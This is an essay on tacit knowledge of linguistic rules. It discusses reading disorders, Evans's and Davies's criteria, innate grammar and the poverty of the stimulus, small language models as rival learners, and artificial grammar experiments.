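Unlike damage, revision can also distinguish the two grammars for strings of "a"s. The front grammar is S → aS | a, and the back grammar is S → Sa | a. Both produce the same strings. A speaker of either who loses the longer option can produce only "a", and one who loses the shorter option can't finish any string. But suppose a teacher corrects "aa" to "ba". In the front grammar, the first letter of "aa" comes from the longer option, so the speaker changes that option to S → bS and now says "bba" instead of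 "aaa". In the back grammar, the first letter comes from the shorter option, so the speaker changes that option to S → b and says "baa". Either speaker might instead treat "ba" as an exception, though, so one lesson may not distinguish the grammars.

Thornton doubts that revision solves the problem, because some other mechanism might produce the same revisions, just as the nutrients produce the same losses. For example, a device could monitor the grid and, whenever one cell changed, alter the rest of its row to match. But the device would have to determine what each of the other nine sentences now means, which requires separating the name's contribution to a sentence from the predicate's. A device that could do this seems to contain the information that the grid lacked. So revision is a better test than loss, even if it isn't decisive.

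### Evidence from real readers

Reading disorders after brain damage provide evidence of this kind. Rosaleen McCarthy and Elizabeth Warrington (1986), in *Phonological Reading*, described a patient, K.T., who had trouble reading words that break the usual rules of English spelling, such as "pint". K.T. read 100% of common regular words correctly and 89% of rarer ones, but only 47% of common irregular words and 26% of rarer ones. In about 85% of the mistakes on irregular words, K.T. pronounced the word as the usual rules would predict, as if "pint" rhymed with "mint". K.T. also read invented words well.

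Elaine Funnell described almost the opposite pattern in 1983. Her patient W.B. could read most real words aloud but couldn't read invented ones. Many psychologists explain such cases by proposing that people have two ways of reading aloud, one that converts letters to sounds by rules and one that retrieves the pronunciations of whole words. On this account, K.T.'s brain damage mainly affected the retrieval of whole words, and W.B.'s mainly affected the use of rules.

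These patients are good evidence that reading known words and reading invented ones have partly separate causes. They are weaker evidence that anyone has a state for each letter-sound rule, because neither patient lost a single rule and kept the others. K.T. might also have read invented words by analogy. A reader who remembers "bin" and "dim" could work out "bim" from them without a general rule about "b". A patient who mispronounced the first letter of every word beginning with "b" but read everything else normally would be much closer to what Davies's example requires.

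Researchers can also look for shared causes in healthy readers with priming, in which one item affects the response to the next. Kenneth Forster and Chris Davis (1991), in *The Density Constraint on Form-Priming in the Naming Task*, found that people start reading a word aloud slightly sooner if another word with the same first letter has just flashed up too briefly for them to notice. A rule reader would show this effect because the first word would already have activated its state for that letter. But a list reader could show it too, because both words start with the same mouth movement, which the first word could lead it to begin preparing.

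Evidence from learning may not show how adults read, because children may sound words out letter by letter and gradually memorise the results. Brain damage shows what adult readers rely on now, although the brain may have reorganised itself since the injury.

### Stored rules and built-in rules

The rule reader might store her rules in something like sentences. A general mechanism would then look up a record with the content "an initial 'b' stands for the sound b" whenever she saw a "b". Or she might have no such record, only a connection from recognising the letter to producing the sound. The rule would then be built into her, as addition is built into Tienson's calculator. In both cases one state is used for 25 strings, so the patterns of loss and revision can be the same. Evans and Davies count both as tacit knowledge of the rule, whereas Tienson counts only the stored record.

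Lewis Carroll gave a reason why not every rule can be a stored record. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle but won't accept the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise agrees and still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs yet another premise, and so on for ever. The same thing could happen inside a reader:

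1. An initial "b" stands for the sound b.
2. "Bat" has an initial "b".
3. So "bat" starts with the sound b.

Suppose a system stores lines 1 and 2 but does nothing with them. We might add the record "If lines 1 and 2 are true, line 3 is true". The system now has three records, but it will never reach line 3 unless something in its construction takes it from the records to that conclusion. Any system that reasons must therefore have at least one rule of inference built in.

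Carroll's regress doesn't show that the rule about "b" or the rule about "wanna" is built in. A system could have one built-in way of applying rules and store the rest as records, as a computer does when it runs a program. To find out whether a person's rule is built in or stored, we could see what else she can do with it. A reader might use a stored record for spelling as well as reading, whereas a built-in connection from letters to sounds needn't work in reverse. This evidence is only suggestive, since an engineer could build a connection that works both ways.

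If the rule about "b" is built in, the reader probably doesn't deduce anything from it. She goes straight from the second line to the third, which doesn't follow from the second alone. The argument is valid only if we add the first line, which her reasoning conforms to but doesn't use as a premise.

Defenders of tacit knowledge could reply that the state plays the same role as a premise, so we should call the transition a tacit deduction. They can use the term this way, but they then lose some of the support they drew from ordinary deduction. The attribution principle relies on counter closure, which covers the premises of a deduction but not its rules of inference. A child can learn that the shop is shut by inferring it from "If it's Sunday, the shop is shut" and "It's Sunday", without knowing any principle of logic stating that the inference is valid. If a built-in rule of grammar is like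 her built-in logic, she can know that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule.

A principle can also describe a system well even if the system neither stores it nor has a mechanism for applying it. *Psychological and Computational Models of Sentence Processing*, a post on a philosophy blog about the brain, argues that the brain neither represents nor embodies some principles about how listeners analyse sentences, even though these principles predict a wide range of behaviour and refer to listeners' mental records of how words group together. If a principle of grammar works this way, there may be no single state in the system that corresponds to it.

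### How to count causes

In both readers, all 125 pronunciations share some causes, such as light, attention and a supply of blood to the brain. If any shared cause were enough, the list reader would tacitly know rules too. Davies's criterion therefore has to require a state that is specific to the strings a rule covers and that provides the rule's information about them. A blindfold stops someone reading all the strings that begin with "b", but it carries no information about how to pronounce "b".

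We also need to decide how finely to divide the causes. Suppose the rule reader has two identical mechanisms for "b" and either can do the job alone. If one fails, she loses no strings, and we might wrongly conclude that she has no state for "b". Or suppose she has five mechanisms, one for "b" before each vowel. If one fails, she loses five strings, not 25. We could say that she knows five narrow rules, or that she knows one rule and has stored it in five places. If she can correct all five after a single lesson on "bat", the mechanisms seem to share some further state, which makes the second description better. Wright complains that Evans doesn't explain when two brain states count as one, and cases like these suggest the gap is serious.

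In *Explanation in Computational Psychology* (1986), Peacocke tried to fill this gap by choosing a level of description. The vision scientist David Marr had distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: what it computes (level 1), which procedure it uses (level 2), and its physical parts (level 3). Peacocke added a level 1.5, which describes the information the procedure draws on but not how the procedure uses it. The rule reader and the list reader are the same at level 1 but differ at level 1.5. Two rule readers can be the same at level 1.5 but differ at level 2, if one works through the letters from left to right and the other deals with all three at once.

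This seems the right place to look for tacit knowledge. It lets us credit a speaker with a grammar without supposing that she goes through its derivations step by step, which Chomsky had said she need not do. But to decide what information a procedure draws on, we usually have to study the procedure itself, not just its results. As Morton (1983) says in a comment on linguistics in *On levels*, a higher-level description never entails a particular lower-level one.

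Systems whose causes overlap only partly are a harder case. Suppose a reader uses her state for "b" in 20 of the 25 strings but has memorised the other five because she sees them so often. It would be pedantic to deny that she knows the rule. In another reader, the strings beginning with "b" share many small causes, but no two strings share exactly the same ones, and each cause also helps with some strings that begin with "d". Damage to any one cause makes her slightly worse at many strings but doesn't stop her from reading any of them. The 15 rules might still describe her reading almost perfectly.

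Human readers might be like this. David Plaut and colleagues (1996), in *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading*, trained artificial networks that used a single set of connections for regular, irregular and invented words. In one simulation, a signal standing in for the words' meanings also helped the network. When the researchers removed that signal, the network did worst on rarer irregular words, as K.T. did. Explaining K.T.'s results therefore doesn't require a separate store of rules.

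Andy Clark discusses what to say about such systems in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*. On one standard view, a set of rules describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, but we shouldn't explain that behaviour by saying that the network knows the rules, explicitly or tacitly. Tacit knowledge could instead come in degrees, so that a system knows a rule to the extent that the transitions covered by the rule share causes of the right kind. This is a reasonable way to describe the system, but it fits awkwardly with the attribution principle, whose conclusion is simply that A knows r. Davies doubted that neural networks meet his criterion, but Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that networks trained on text can.

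### Wright's criticisms of Evans

Even if we have found the shared causes, Wright sees no need to describe them with a theory of meaning. We could keep the list of 100 sentences and add causal claims, such as that one brain state is involved in understanding every sentence containing "a". Those claims would explain why the speaker loses ten sentences together, and they don't mention what "a" means.

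His alternative works for losses but not for revisions. If we know only that 25 pronunciations share a state, we can predict that they will fail together, but not what the reader will say if the state changes. To predict that, we have to specify what the state contributes, which is the sound at the start of the string. Specifying what every state contributes gives us the 15 rules. The same goes for "a" and John. Thornton reports that Wright also worried that the shared states might be sensitive only to the form of sentences and not to their meaning. Alexander Miller answers that if a theory has to yield the right meanings for whole sentences, it is a theory of meaning whatever the content of its axioms.

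Wright also noticed that the theory has 21 axioms, but Evans gives the speaker only 20 states. Her states for the names and predicates already dispose her to understand their combinations, so she needs no further state for the axiom about combining them. Yet no sentence meanings follow from the theory without that axiom.

Davies compares two versions of the theory. One has the separate combining axiom, and the other builds the method of combination into each of the ten predicate axioms, so it needs only 20 axioms rather than 21. This is the 5% difference in the title of his 1987 paper, *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory: Can a 5% Difference Matter?* Suppose speakers decide to use "Fa" to mean that John used to be bald, and to treat every other sentence in the same way. Someone with a separate state for combining words could reinterpret all 100 sentences by changing that one state. Someone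 without it would have to change ten predicate states, each affecting ten sentences. The 20 states that Evans describes fit the second speaker better, so he seems to have attached his account to the wrong theory, a mistake that is easy to correct.

Wright also complains that Evans's definitions of these states are circular. Evans defines knowing what "a" refers to as being disposed to judge sentences containing "a" correctly, given that one knows their predicates, and he defines knowing a predicate in the same way, given that one knows the names. Wright accepts that this reflects how we ordinarily think about understanding words, but he wants a disposition to be described independently. A causal account may be able to do this by identifying all the states together, as the 20 states that, in pairs, produce the 100 judgements.

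Wright's remaining point is that, if Evans is right, philosophers can't tell which axioms speakers know without studying how those speakers learn and lose words. Philosophers have mostly taken their categories from Frege's logic and consulted their own intuitions about meaning instead. Wright is right about this, but it is an objection to the philosophers' method, not to Evans.

Wright suggests that a theory of meaning might instead resemble a program for a homing pigeon. We could work out at a desk what information would be enough to get a pigeon home from an unfamiliar place, and then investigate how real pigeons embody such a program. The pigeon needn't have a separate brain state for each item in the program. This makes the theorist's job easier, but many different programs would get the pigeon home. If nothing more specific has to correspond to a program's items, we can no longer choose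 between programs in the way that made Evans's proposal attractive. Wright admits that it is unclear what a system must be like to embody information.

### Structure without knowledge

An organ with three keyboards of five keys each can produce 125 chords if a player presses one key on each keyboard. Each key sounds its own pipe, so breaking one pipe spoils 25 chords, and retuning it changes the same 25. The organ has the same pattern of shared causes as the rule reader, and it passes the tests of loss and revision. But nobody would say that it knows which note goes with which key.

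Davies could answer that the reader's inputs and outputs have content, whereas the organ's don't. A string of letters represents a word, and the reader comes to believe something about how the word sounds. That difference is real, but it lies in what surrounds the 15 states, not in how they are organised. Their organisation helps determine which rule to attribute, if we attribute any, but it doesn't show that the reader knows the rule.

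Evans denied that such states are beliefs. Wright repeats his example of a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food. The rat only avoids the food, though we might casually say it believes the food is poisonous. A person with that belief could warn her family, poison an enemy, or take small doses to build up resistance, depending on what else she believed and wanted. Tacit knowledge of an axiom about "a" seems to be used only for understanding sentences that contain "a". Wright thinks the case for calling the speaker's state a belief is even weaker than the case for the rat's, because we can't say what desire would lead her to use the axiom this way, or what she would do with it if her desires were different.

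Thornton concludes that tacit knowledge in this sense "isn't any form of knowledge". He accepts that Evans and Davies have found good ways to narrow down the rival theories, but he argues that the speaker need not grasp the concepts in the theory that remains and can't give it as a reason for anything. Anyone who counts as knowledge only what a person can reason with will agree with him, but what we call the state may not matter to someone who wants to know why it caused a patient to lose 25 words and not one.

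Wright also says that we would take the rat's belief more seriously if the rat moved some of the poison to a rival's feeding place, kept its young away from the rest, and put a little in the experimenter's tea. Similarly, if the state that gives a reader the sound of "b" also helped her to spell, to think of words that alliterate and to correct a child's reading, it would be less like a pipe in the organ and more like something she knows.

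## Whether the tacitly known premises are innate

Nobody is born knowing the "wanna" rule, because it is a rule of English, and a child of English parents raised in Denmark could grow up speaking only Danish. Defenders of innate grammar therefore use the argument from a tacit deduction twice. They say first that a speaker's verdicts come from rules of English that she tacitly knows, and then that she deduced those rules as a child from what she heard and from universals common to all human languages, which she never had to learn. Philosophers made similar claims about geometry and logic long before anyone made them about grammar.

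### Plato, Locke and Leibniz

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and asks a slave boy for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy says four feet, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. He next tries three feet, which gives nine. After Socrates draws the diagonal and asks more questions, the boy sees that a square built on the diagonal has the right area. Socrates says that he has taught the boy nothing, so the boy must already have had the knowledge in him.

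A natural objection is that Socrates' questions were leading. Stich (2011), in *The Idea of Innateness*, suggests that a defender of Plato could reply that the questions might set off a process that produces the belief without supplying its content, as pressing a switch makes a tape recorder play a message already on the tape. But Socrates drew the diagonal himself, so he supplied some of the content. The boy could see that each step was right, but this may reflect a general ability to reason rather than stored knowledge of geometry.

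Descartes compared innate ideas to diseases such as gout that run in certain families. A baby in such a family is born without gout but with a disposition to develop it. Stich turns this into a definition. A belief is innate if, from the start of someone's life, it has been true that he has it or would come to have it at the appropriate age in the normal course of events. A belief can therefore be innate in an infant who doesn't hold it yet. But the definition is too broad, because it also counts as innate the beliefs that things fall when dropped and that water quenches thirst, which children normally come to hold.

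Locke attacked innate principles in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He took his opponents to argue that some principles must be innate because all mankind agrees on them. He answered that universal agreement might have another explanation, and that it doesn't exist, since much of mankind has never heard of principles such as "Whatever is, is". He also thought it nearly contradictory to say that a truth is imprinted on a mind that doesn't perceive it.

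Leibniz replied in *New Essays*, a dialogue in which one character speaks for Locke. He accepted that universal agreement doesn't prove a principle innate, since smoking tobacco had spread to nearly all nations in less than a century. But he saw no contradiction in innate principles that nobody notices. People rarely think of the principle that a statement and its denial can't both be true, but everyone relies on it, for example when they are annoyed by a liar who contradicts himself. Leibniz compared this with everyday arguments that leave out a premise. Someone who says "She's a surgeon, so she must have a medical degree" relies on the premise that surgeons have medical degrees, without stating it or even thinking of it.

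This answers the charge of contradiction well, but it gives little support to innate grammar. The person who argues about the surgeon learned the missing premise and can state it if questioned, whereas a speaker who can't explain what is wrong with "Who do you wanna win?" can't state hers. Universals of grammar would also fail Leibniz's own test for innateness. He thought that we prove a principle innate by showing that its certainty comes only from what is within us, so he counted all of arithmetic and geometry as innate. Linguists can't establish universals by reflection, because they have to compare languages. According to Stich, Leibniz confused what causes a belief with what justifies it. A belief about grammar could be innate in its cause even though a linguist would need evidence to justify it.

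### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky argued from how little children have to go on. *Innate Ideas, Nativism*, an encyclopedia article, describes such "poverty of the stimulus" arguments as the most common way of defending innateness. The standard example is how to turn a statement into a yes/no question. "The dog is barking" becomes "Is the dog barking?" A child could conclude from this that she should move the first auxiliary (a verb such as "is", "can" or "will") to the front, or that she should move the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules come apart when the subject contains a clause of its own:

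- Statement: "The dog that is in the garden is barking."
- First-auxiliary rule: "Is the dog that in the garden is barking?"
- Main-clause rule: "Is the dog that is in the garden barking?"

Only the main-clause rule gives good English. The argument then runs:

1. Children who learn English reliably come to use the main-clause rule.
2. They hear too little that would count against the first-auxiliary rule, and nobody tells them that it is wrong.
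3. A learner with no bias towards particular kinds of grammatical rule could not reliably choose the main-clause rule from so little evidence.
4. So children have an innate bias, specific to language, towards rules like the main-clause rule.

The first line is fairly well supported. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1987 experiment in which children consistently used the main-clause rule from about age four and a half.

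Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz disputed the second line of argument in 2002. They objected that linguists had asserted it without counting, and they found the supposedly missing kind of sentence in newspapers and in speech to children. A child who hears "Is the toy that was on the chair broken?" has evidence against the first-auxiliary rule. Julie Legate and Charles Yang replied in the same year with counts from speech to children. Yang and colleagues report that such sentences made up less than 0.1% of the total. Legate and Yang argued that this was too little, because children of about the same age learn other rules from much more common evidence.

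Yang and colleagues' own count is 0.22%. Even 0.1% may be a lot. If a child hears ten million words in sentences of about five words each, 0.1% of those sentences is about 2,000. She might also learn from other sentences that "the dog that is in the garden" behaves as a unit, because "it" can replace the whole phrase. So the counts alone don't settle whether she has enough evidence. The restriction on "wanna" is a better case for Chomsky in one respect. Yang and colleagues list no direct evidence for it, yet children judge such sentences much as adults do by the age of three years and eleven months. But a child who stored "wanna" as a separate word, and used it only in the ways she had heard, might never need the restriction.

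The third line has to be about grammar in particular. Stich points out that almost every belief is partly innate if we count as innate whatever a belief contains beyond the evidence for it. Someone who has watched a few armadillos eat may conclude that all armadillos are omnivorous, which doesn't follow from what she saw. She needs some innate tendency to generalise, but nobody would say she has innate knowledge of armadillos.

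Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that children have a bias, and a bias needn't be something they know. A child might reason from the tacit premise that rules of grammar apply to phrases, or her mind might store sentences only as phrases inside phrases, leaving her unable to formulate the first-auxiliary rule. To get from a bias to knowledge, Graves, Katz and their colleagues needed the second tacit deduction. In their version, which Mellema (1973) quotes in *Problems in the Philosophy of Linguistics*, the child's innate principles and the sentences she hears together determine a grammar, so the grammar follows deductively from them. This requires very strong principles. "Rules apply to phrases" would exclude the first-auxiliary rule but leave countless other grammars, and the child can't deduce the grammar of English unless her principles exclude all of them.

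### Johnston's sparrows

Johnston thinks this second deduction fails even if we grant that speakers tacitly know some rules. It uses Fodor's principle that like effects have like causes to infer, from the similar behaviour of all speakers, that they all know the same set of universals. But just as different grammars can fit the same sentences, incompatible sets of universals might fit all the languages that people speak. In that case we can't say which set anyone knows, or assume that everyone knows the same one.

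Johnston uses her sparrows to explain why this matters. Most of the possible explanations of their nest building, such as a brain structure, give the birds no knowledge. We might even discover that each explanation was true of some sparrows. We could then divide them into sub-species, but we wouldn't have to, just as we don't need a single explanation of why people smoke. So an explanation of an instinct need not involve knowledge and can vary between animals. Johnston says that an explanation by innate ideas must involve knowledge. She says it also can't vary between people, because Descartes clearly didn't intend their innate ideas to differ significantly. The doctrine that Locke attacked was likewise about principles common to all mankind.

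Johnston seems too quick to infer from our ability to construct incompatible sets of universals that speakers can't all have the same set. They might, although we couldn't tell which set it was. Shared biology makes this likely. Mellema remarks that few would dispute that a child would have learned any human language if brought up among its speakers. The simplest explanation is that all children inherit much the same equipment for learning languages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, defenders of innateness now appeal to natural processes such as evolution, whereas Plato appealed to a previous life and Descartes to God.

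Evolution gives weaker grounds than God would for expecting innate principles to be uniform. If two sets of universals led children to speak in exactly the same way, natural selection would not favour either set. Common descent could still have given everyone the same set, but people also inherit different blood groups from common ancestors. It is also unclear that innate ideas have to be uniform. Descartes compared them to diseases that are innate only in certain families. If two groups had different innate principles and still learned each other's languages, there would be no universal knowledge of grammar, but each group's principles would still be innate.

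Shared biology doesn't satisfy Johnston's other requirement. It may explain why all speakers have the same mechanism for learning language, but all sparrows may also share a brain structure for building nests, and Johnston would still say that this structure doesn't give them any knowledge. A defender of innate knowledge needs a separate reason to think that the human mechanism contains principles that the child knows.

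### Whether an innate belief can be knowledge

Roy Edgley argued in 1970 that even if a child has a true innate belief that rules of grammar apply to phrases, the belief can't be knowledge, because nothing could justify it. As Mellema reports, Edgley allowed that the basic principles of logic need no justification. But universals of grammar could have been otherwise, so knowing them requires evidence, and a child can't have collected evidence about language before she was born.

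In *Is Innate Knowledge Even Possible?*, Peter Carruthers gives a more general version of this argument. If knowledge requires justification, the child's reason for one innate belief would have to be another innate belief, which would need a further one, and so on. A few beliefs may need no support from others, such as someone's belief that she is in pain, but a belief about all human languages isn't like that. Carruthers also considers whether innate beliefs could justify one another, but objects that someone who read Jane Austen's *Emma* as a child, mistook it for a biography and then forgot where her beliefs came from would have beliefs that fit together well but aren't justified.

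Carruthers escapes the regress by denying that knowledge requires justification. A small child who sees her father washing up knows that he is doing so, though she can't defend her belief. Carruthers concludes that knowledge is true belief caused by a reliable process, a view called reliabilism. Such a process generally produces true beliefs and could have detected the error if this belief had been false. An innate belief is therefore knowledge if it is true and originated in a reliable process, whether or not the believer can give a reason for it.

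In "Innate Knowledge" (1975), Alvin Goldman argued that animals sometimes have innate knowledge. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), he proposed a version of what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. If this theory is right, Edgley's argument fails even if knowledge requires justification. Johnston complains that the 1975 paper allows incompatible propositions to be innately known. But incompatible propositions can't both be known if people and animals can know only what is true. She may mean that any evidence that an animal knows one proposition would equally support the claim that it knows an incompatible one, a problem she also raises for grammar.

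The reliabilist still has to find a reliable origin for innate beliefs. In a later chapter, *The Case for Innate Knowledge*, Carruthers says that natural selection is the only candidate consistent with current science. But Feldman argues that natural selection need not favour reliable ways of forming beliefs. A rabbit that takes every rustle for a fox is usually wrong, but it may live longer than one that waits to be sure.

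Universals of grammar are a special case, because an innate belief in one can make it true. Suppose every child innately believes that the rules of all human languages apply to phrases, and therefore never learns a language with any other kind of rule. Such languages will then have no native speakers, so the belief will be true. Natural selection didn't have to match the belief to any fact about language that existed beforehand. A reliabilist can accept this as knowledge, because the process could hardly be more reliable. It is an odd sort of knowledge, though, because a quite different universal would have been true if children had innately believed in it instead.

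Mellema also rejected the demand for justification, two years before Goldman's 1975 paper, but he argued from what speakers know. In his example, a foreigner asks a native speaker about a sentence she has never heard, and she knows that it is grammatical. Mellema assumes that she can know this only by deducing it from what she heard as a child together with the universals. If she didn't know the universals, she wouldn't know that the sentence is grammatical. Since she does know that it is, she must know the universals, even though nothing justifies her belief in them. Mellema concludes that knowledge doesn't always require justification.

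This argument works only if she deduced her verdict from the universals. Someone who thinks that her mind simply stores sentences as phrases can agree that she knows the sentence is grammatical and still insist that knowledge requires justification. Mellema himself notes that we may explain a person's reliability by crediting him with knowledge and later find a better explanation. For example, we may suppose that someone who keeps winning at the racetrack knows a lot about horses, and then discover that he has been doping them.

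### Language models as rival learners

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from examples of text, and its designers usually build no rules of grammar into it. If one learned the main-clause rule from no more language than a child hears, it would be a counterexample to the third line of Chomsky's argument. Commercial models don't meet this condition because they train on vastly more text. Yang and colleagues cite estimates that children hear 6 to 60 million words by the age of five.

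Early attempts mostly failed. In 2005, a model that only tracked short sequences of words appeared to learn how to form questions, but by 2008 other researchers had found that such models failed on other types of sentence. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on about ten million words of conversation with young children, but the networks also failed to learn the main-clause rule.

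Yang and colleagues obtained better results in 2026. They trained several types of model on 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters of which was transcribed speech. They tested the models on questions, on "wanna" and on two other phenomena that linguists have used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. Each test item is a pair such as "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" and "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The neural networks did better than chance (50%) after only 10 million words. As their training data grew, however, they learned less efficiently than children do, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Giving the models three kinds of built-in bias, two of them specific to language, improved their grammar in general but didn't consistently help with the four phenomena.

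Better than chance is a low standard, since a model that was right 60% of the time would not have learned what a five-year-old knows. The pairs can also be too easy. The researchers' example for "wanna" is "When do you wanna laugh?" against "Who do you wanna laugh?" A model might prefer the "when" question just because "laugh", unlike "beat", doesn't take a person as its object. To rule this out, we would need to check that its preference is weaker when both questions contain "want to", since "Who do you want to laugh?" is grammatical.

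Language models have done worse on stricter tests. English speakers accept "He trusted Jack after seeing Ann" but reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", because a question word can't move out of a clause like "after seeing Ann". Yang and colleagues report that in a 2025 study, models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn this restriction and a similar one on clauses beginning with words like "whether".

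Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) review such studies in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* and conclude that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of language generally perform below human level. They also argue that the training is less childlike than it looks. Many of the studies belong to the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on at most 10 or 100 million words. One of the best entries in 2025 went through 100 million words ten times, for a total of a billion words, whereas a child hears each conversation once. Another of that year's best entries trained on no speech addressed to children. Bazin and colleagues add that people can judge a single sentence without comparing it to a matching one, and that a model's probabilities may depend mainly on what sentences mean.

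However, *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study in which training on speech addressed to children didn't consistently help models learn grammar in English, French or German. Changing the learner rather than the text may be more promising. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that models learned language better when their memory for recent words faded, as it does in people. A fading memory is a built-in limitation that isn't specific to grammar. If children learn the main-clause rule partly because of limitations like this one, they may need an innate bias but no innate universals.

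How much any of this counts against innate universals depends on what their defenders claim. If they say that innate universals are the only possible explanation of how children learn grammar, a single network that learned it from the same evidence without them would refute the claim. If they say that universals are the best explanation, we also need evidence that children learn in the way the network does, for example by making the same mistakes in the same order. Without that evidence, the network's success might show only that grammar can be learned without innate universals, not that children learn it that way.

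A network's failure is hard to interpret too. Networks trained on text lack many things that children have, such as the sight of what people are talking about and a reason to ask about it. Yang and colleagues point out that blind children learn language, so sight can't be essential, but blind children still talk to people who answer them. A network might therefore fail because it lacks conversation rather than because it lacks universals.

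Even if a network learned every rule of English as easily as a child does, that would threaten only the claim that the universals are innate. A speaker could still have learned the main-clause rule from what she heard and know it tacitly, and we might have to consider whether the network knew it too.

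## Experiments on people, infants and animals

Rival accounts of how an English speaker judges "Who do you wanna win?" are hard to rule out, partly because nobody recorded everything she heard as a child. Psychologists can avoid this problem by inventing a few rules and controlling every example a learner is given. If the learner then treats new examples as the rules require, the psychologists can list the rival explanations and design an experiment to test each one.

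### Strings of letters

In 1967 Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters without telling them that a set of rules, or grammar, had generated the strings. He then told them that there were rules, but not what they were, and asked them which new strings followed the rules. They got about 79% right, where guessing would have given 50%, although they couldn't state the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously learned the structure of the grammar.

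His grammars were fairly complicated, but a smaller one is enough to illustrate the rival explanations. Suppose every string is one or more Xs between two Ts or two Vs. Someone memorises TXT, TXXT, VXV and VXXV, then has to judge three new strings.

| New string | Follows the rule? | Every pair of neighbouring letters familiar? |
|---|---|---|
| TXXXT | Yes | Yes |
| TTXX | No | No (TT is new) |
| TXXXV | No | Yes |

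If we test her only on the first two strings, she can get both right by remembering which pairs of letters she has seen. She needs the rule, or something like it, only for the third.

Perruchet and Pacteau argued in 1990 that Reber's participants had relied on fragments of the letter strings they studied. They gave some people whole strings to study and others only the pairs of letters that made up the strings. The two groups did equally well once the researchers excluded test strings that began with a forbidden letter. People were also much better at rejecting strings that contained a forbidden pair than strings that had permitted pairs in the wrong order. Participants could recognise the pairs they had seen, and this was enough to account for how well they sorted the strings. If Perruchet and Pacteau are right, Reber's participants used explicit knowledge and seemed unable to report it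 only because the experimenters had asked them about rules.

The obvious way to rule out this rival explanation is to use more strings like TXXXV. In 1996 Knowlton and Squire balanced their test so that the fragments in the ungrammatical strings were as familiar as those in the grammatical ones, and people still favoured the grammatical strings. Memory for the measured fragments can't explain this preference. But people may have noticed where in a string a fragment occurred, or which letters tended to come first and last, without learning the grammar.

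Lee Brooks and John Vokey defended another rival explanation, that people compare each new string with whole strings they remember. VXXT breaks the rule of the small grammar but differs from VXXV by only one letter. TXXXXXXT follows the rule but doesn't look much like anything in the training list. When Vokey and Brooks varied similarity and grammaticality separately in 1992, both made people more likely to accept a string, so similarity to a single remembered string explains only part of the sorting.

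Reber could also reply that people can transfer what they have learned to new letters, as he had found in 1969. Someone trained on Ts, Xs and Vs may do better than chance with strings such as BLLB, and memory for pairs of letters can't explain this because she has never seen B next to L. But Brooks and Vokey pointed out that she could still compare whole strings, since BLLB resembles TXXT in having two identical letters between two others. She would have to notice an abstract similarity, but she wouldn't need a rule that covered all the strings. So transfer is strong evidence against the simplest version of the fragment account, but it is compatible with the comparison account if the comparisons are abstract.

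### Whether the knowledge is unconscious

Experimenters who have shown that people know more than a list of fragments still have to show that those people can't report what they know. Asking them to describe the rules is a poor test, because they may hesitate to volunteer something they know, and they may have sorted the strings by something other than the rules. David Shanks and Mark St. John argued in 1994 that a test of awareness has to target the information people actually used.

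One alternative is to ask people how confident they are. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people sorted 65% of strings correctly when they said they were literally guessing. Their confidence also did not predict when they were right. But the figure comes from only ten people, whose scores varied a lot, and it barely reaches conventional statistical significance. Reports of confidence are also unreliable, because someone may say "guess" when she has a faint but conscious inkling, and a few such answers would raise the average.

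Another test is whether people can control how they use what they know. In *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, participants chose between a string that fitted the training strings and one that didn't. Anyone who consciously knows which string fits should be able to pick the other one on request. But when asked for the string that broke the pattern, participants were still quite likely to choose the one that followed it. When asked for the well-formed string, they tended to choose correctly on trials where they thought they were guessing. Both results held for strings whose only fault was a mismatch between letters far apart, like the first and last letters of TXXXV. This is better evidence than the confidence ratings alone, because one experiment addresses both the fragment account and the problem of awareness. It still doesn't identify the rule people used, because someone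 could detect many such mismatches without having the whole grammar.

Dienes and Scott distinguished structural knowledge from judgment knowledge, which helps to relate these experiments to ordinary grammar. *Learning simple and complex artificial grammars* describes structural knowledge as knowledge of how the training strings are built, and judgment knowledge as knowledge of whether a new string has the same structure. Either can be conscious or unconscious. A speaker who is sure that "Who do you wanna win?" is wrong, but has no idea why, has conscious judgment knowledge, and any structural knowledge she has is unconscious.

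To find out which kind people were using, Dienes and Scott asked them after each answer whether they had guessed, followed an intuition, applied a rule or remembered something. Guesses and intuitions both suggest that any structural knowledge is unconscious, but someone following an intuition is aware of knowing that the string fits, unlike someone who is guessing.

Accurate intuitions are better evidence for tacit knowledge than guesses are, even though guesses seem to involve no awareness at all. The attribution principle starts from something the person knows, and a person with an accurate intuition knows the conclusion and lacks only the reason for it. Somebody who thinks she is guessing, and who is right 65% of the time, hardly knows that the string in front of her is grammatical. We may need an unconscious state to explain why she beats chance, but we can't use the principle to show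 that she knows that state's content.

Dienes and Scott also had some people generate random numbers while they studied the strings. According to the table of experiments in *Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning*, this didn't affect how well they later sorted new strings, but they were less likely to say they had used rules or memories. This suggests that sorting didn't depend much on conscious rules. However, the same table lists an earlier experiment by Dienes, Broadbent and Berry in which generating random numbers did make people worse at sorting.

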